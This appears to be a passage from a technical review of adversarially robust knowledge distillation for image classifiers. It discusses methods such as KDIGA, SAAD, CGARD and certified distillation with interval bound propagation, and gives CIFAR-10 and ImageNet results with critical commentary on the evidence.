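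Shao and colleagues also prove that the student can be at least as robust as its teacher. The proof assumes that the student's distillation loss is exactly zero on every example and that the networks are linear throughout the region where the teacher is robust. The loss can't be exactly zero, because it includes cross-entropy on the true label, which is zero only at a probability of 1, and a softmax with finite logits never reaches 1. With more than two classes, matching the loss gradient also determines only one weighted combination of the logits' gradients. The theorem therefore describes an ideal limit and does not guarantee the robustness of any trained student.

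In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the teacher was a wide residual network trained with TRADES, and the student was a MobileNetV2. "Non-linearity" is the student's $\gamma$ for changes of up to 8/255, and the last column is the L2 norm of the difference between the student's and teacher's gradients.

| Student | Clean accuracy | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Non-linearity | Gradient difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
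| Independent | 91.82% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 21.7 | 4.10 |
| Ordinary distillation | 92.56% | 12.55% | 5.97% | 10.3 | 1.96 |
| KDIGA | 93.03% | 30.16% | 17.81% | 4.9 | 0.59 |
| Robust distillation | 91.65% | 49.49% | 20.73% | 3.0 | 0.57 |
| KDIGA and robust distillation | 92.22% | 53.46% | 25.85% | 2.4 | 0.34 |

Ordinary distillation halved the student's non-linearity, a direct measure of input smoothness. But the teacher was adversarially trained, and Shao and colleagues don't report non-linearity for a student of an ordinary teacher. The reduction could come from this teacher's smoothness rather than from soft labels in general.

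KDIGA is roughly as robust as robust distillation at 8/255 but 19 points behind at 4/255, though Shao and colleagues describe the two as comparable. They also gave the true labels half the weight in every method, which probably reduced the robustness of robust distillation. Goldblum and colleagues' student, trained with a similar teacher and no weight on the true labels, reached 50.42% at 8/255.

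KDIGA's advantage over ordinary distillation was larger on ImageNet. A ResNet-18 was distilled from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and tested against PGD changes of up to 0.003 per pixel, less than one step on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Its robust accuracy was 1.5% with ordinary distillation and 37.5% with KDIGA, while its clean accuracy fell from 66.3% to 54.2%. A ResNet-18 distilled from a vision transformer with no adversarial training was also more robust than its teacher, at 25.0% against 6.0% under AutoAttack, so the gradient term must do more than pass on the teacher's robustness.

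### When a stronger teacher makes a weaker student

A more robust teacher often doesn't produce a more robust student. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* compared 15 publicly available robust teachers on CIFAR-10, each with a ResNet-18 student. The table shows four of these teachers, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack. "Late drop" is how many points the student's accuracy under PGD fell from its peak during training to the end of training.

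| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Late drop | Student's variance | Transferable examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 | 0.006 | 98.1% |
| WRN-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 | 0.027 | 67.7% |
| WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 | 0.083 | 19.9% |
| WRN-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 | 0.306 | 14.9% |

The strongest teacher's student was eight points less robust than the weakest teacher's. Teacher size doesn't explain this, since the smallest of the four teachers produced the worst student.

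The last column is the share of training images on which an attack on the student transfers to the teacher. Under the paper's definition, an attack on the student transfers if the teacher's output under it is at least as close to the teacher's output under an attack on the teacher itself as to its output on the original image. Suppose there are two classes, and the teacher gives cat a probability of 0.9 on the original image, 0.6 under the attack on itself and 0.7 under the attack on the student. The divergence from the 0.7 output to the 0.9 output is 0.15, and to the 0.6 output it is 0.02, so the attack transfers even though the teacher still answers cat. Across the teachers, students were generally more robust when this share was higher.

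The paper attributes the failures to variance, which the researchers estimated by training students on different halves of the data and measuring how much the students' predictions under attack differed. Variance was higher when the teacher gave confident answers to images altered to fool the student, and students with high variance lost more robustness late in training. The explanation is that a teacher that is 99% sure of everything provides little more information than ordinary labels, so the student loses the regularising effect of soft labels. When the researchers mixed true labels into a good teacher's outputs, variance rose steadily with the share of true labels.

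Their method, SAAD, gives more weight to images on which an attack on the student leaves the teacher uncertain. The weight is the entropy of the teacher's output on the altered image:

$$w_i = H\big(p(x_i+\delta_i)\big)$$

Weighting by entropy gives an output split 0.6 and 0.4 between two classes a weight of 0.67, about 12 times the 0.056 for a split of 0.99 and 0.01. Entropy is a proxy for the transfer test, which would require a separate, computationally heavy attack on the teacher.

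With the WRN-94-16 teacher, SAAD's student reached 50.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.94% for the best earlier distillation method and 46.46% for TRADES, which uses no teacher. The gains over the best earlier method were smaller on CIFAR-100 (27.58% against 24.81%) and TinyImageNet (23.42% against 22.52%). SAAD hardly helped with a teacher that already worked well (52.69% against 52.55%). Both of those figures are higher than SAAD's result with the much stronger WRN-94-16, so choosing a suitable teacher mattered more than reweighting the images.

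### Does transfer make the student robust?

A very robust student can still have a high share of transferable examples. High transfer means that the student and teacher share weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often attacks on the student succeed. It only measures how the teacher reacts to attacks made on the student.

A correlation across teachers doesn't show that transfer causes robustness. The paper's analysis used an earlier method called RSLAD, in which the teacher labels only the original images, as the formula in Melis and colleagues shows. The teacher's output on adversarial images made to fool the student never enters the loss, so it can't affect the student directly. More likely, the teacher's confidence affects both transfer and robustness. A moderately confident teacher gives softer labels in training, and its output also shifts more easily under attack. The causation could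 also run the other way, since a student that has learned more from its teacher will share more of its weaknesses.

Two further results in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* suggest that transfer by itself has at most a modest effect on robustness. Training on only the 4,839 transferable images gave 44.00% robust accuracy, compared with 43.05% for the other 45,161 and 44.42% for all of them. The two groups differ by only about one point, compared with 11 points between the best and worst teachers in the table, although the transferable group is just a tenth of the data. SAAD raised the share of transferable examples for the WRN-94-16 teacher only from 19.9% to 32.6%, yet that teacher's student became almost as robust as the WRN-70-16 teacher's, which had a share of 67.7%.

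### Images the student can't learn

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), Lee and Chung, who also developed SAAD, now count the shortage of transferable examples among the "symptoms rather than causes". They trace the problem to training images that a small network can't learn to classify robustly.

To find these images, they trained 60 models per architecture on CIFAR-10, using six training methods and ten random seeds. They then collected the training images that all 60 got wrong under attack, even at each model's best point in training. There were 8,979 such images out of 50,000 for MobileNetV2 and 5,217 for ResNet-18, but only 1,559 for the much larger WRN-34-10. A large teacher may therefore be confident about an image because of a feature that its student can't represent.

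They analyze this mismatch theoretically in a two-layer network with two classes. Each input has one informative patch, and the remaining patches are random noise. The informative patch usually contains a feature the student can learn, but in a few inputs it contains one the student can't represent. As in ordinary distillation at a temperature of 1, the slope of the loss with respect to the student's score for the correct class is the student's probability for that class minus the teacher's.

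On an unlearnable input, the student starts with a score near 0 and a probability near one half. If the teacher is equally unsure, the slope of the loss with respect to the score is zero, so training on that input doesn't change the student. If the teacher is certain, the slope is −0.5, and training keeps pushing the score up. The input has no real features the student can learn, so the student memorises its noise instead. An attacker can then add the memorised pattern to a new input and turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

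Lee and Chung prove that, in this model, the student's error on learnable inputs under attack approaches zero with the uncertain teacher and is at least about one half with the confident one. The student learns the useful feature in both cases. The proof assumes that unlearnable inputs are rare, that training attacks alter only the informative patch, and that the student cannot detect the second feature. The proof shows that the mechanism can work, but not how much of the failure in deep networks is due to it.

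Experiments on real images fit the theory. The researchers replaced up to 20% of the learnable CIFAR-10 images in a set with unlearnable ones. The student of a confident teacher became less robust as the share of unlearnable images rose, while the student of an uncertain teacher stayed stable. This is better evidence of a cause than a comparison across teachers, because the teacher stayed the same while the data changed.

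Lee and Chung also propose a way to choose a teacher before distillation. They take the images that a single adversarially trained model gets wrong under attack and measure the average entropy of each candidate teacher's outputs on them. Students tended to be more robust when their teacher had higher entropy, but less robust when the teacher itself was more robust. In a comparison of two teachers across five distillation methods, students of the teacher with an entropy of 0.059 averaged 40.68% accuracy under AutoAttack, while students of the teacher with an entropy of 1.882 (the maximum for ten classes is 2.30) averaged 50.59%.

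### Recent white-box and transfer results

Methods published in 2026 improve on one another by small amounts. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes CGARD, which makes two altered versions of each training image. One is hard for the student, and the other is at least as easy for the teacher as the original. The student is trained to match its output on the hard version to the teacher's outputs on both. The table compares CGARD with other methods for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give accuracy on PGD examples built on other robust networks.

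| Training | Teacher? | Clean | AutoAttack | From a WRN | From a VGG-19 | From a MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | No | 82.50% | 48.04% | 65.21% | 63.84% | 63.25% |
| Squeeze training | No | 83.43% | 50.01% | 66.92% | 66.41% | 66.10% |
| Goldblum and colleagues' method | Yes | 83.29% | 50.01% | 66.25% | 65.57% | 64.85% |
| AdaAD | Yes | 84.28% | 52.02% | 66.80% | 66.59% | 66.15% |
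| CGARD | Yes | 82.96% | 52.46% | 66.94% | 66.60% | 66.19% |

Squeeze training is a form of adversarial training that also uses altered images with a low loss. AdaAD looks for altered images on which the student and teacher disagree most.

The best student trained with a teacher (CGARD) beat the best one trained without a teacher (squeeze training) by about 2.5 points under AutoAttack, but by less than 0.2 points on each set of attacks transferred from other networks. The paper reports no spread between runs, so the gaps under 0.2 points may be chance.

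A related method, *CARD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses the trained student to refine its teacher, then resumes training the student with the refined teacher. One cycle improved AutoAttack accuracy by 0.03 to 0.85 points in all 12 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The student's size can matter far more. In *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, a student with 1 million parameters scored 44.29% under AutoAttack, and one with 21 million scored 53.52%.

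### Proving that an image is safe

Attacks give only an upper limit on an image's margin, while verification gives a lower limit by proving that no permitted change can alter the network's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier finds such a proof.

Melis and colleagues combined robust distillation with interval bound propagation, which passes the full range of permitted pixel values through the network and calculates the range of scores that could result. If the correct class's lowest possible score is higher than every other class's highest, the answer can't change. Their loss is

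$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,q(x+\delta)\big)+\alpha\,L_{\text{interval}}$$

where $L_{\text{interval}}$ is the loss for the worst scores in that range.

On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255, the student had a clean accuracy of 79.21% and a certified accuracy of 65.08%, so about two thirds of the test images have a proven margin of at least 2/255. At 8/255, a second student had a clean accuracy of 53.69% and a certified accuracy of 35.84%. Its teacher was more accurate on clean images (73.55%) and under AutoAttack (41.99% against 36.69%), but the verifier couldn't prove the teacher robust on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

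Most of the certified margin comes from the interval term rather than the teacher. An earlier method, MTL-IBP, combines the same interval loss with ordinary adversarial training, using true labels instead of a teacher's outputs. Its certified accuracy was 64.41% at 2/255 and 35.41% at 8/255, so replacing the labels with a robust teacher's outputs added about half a point.
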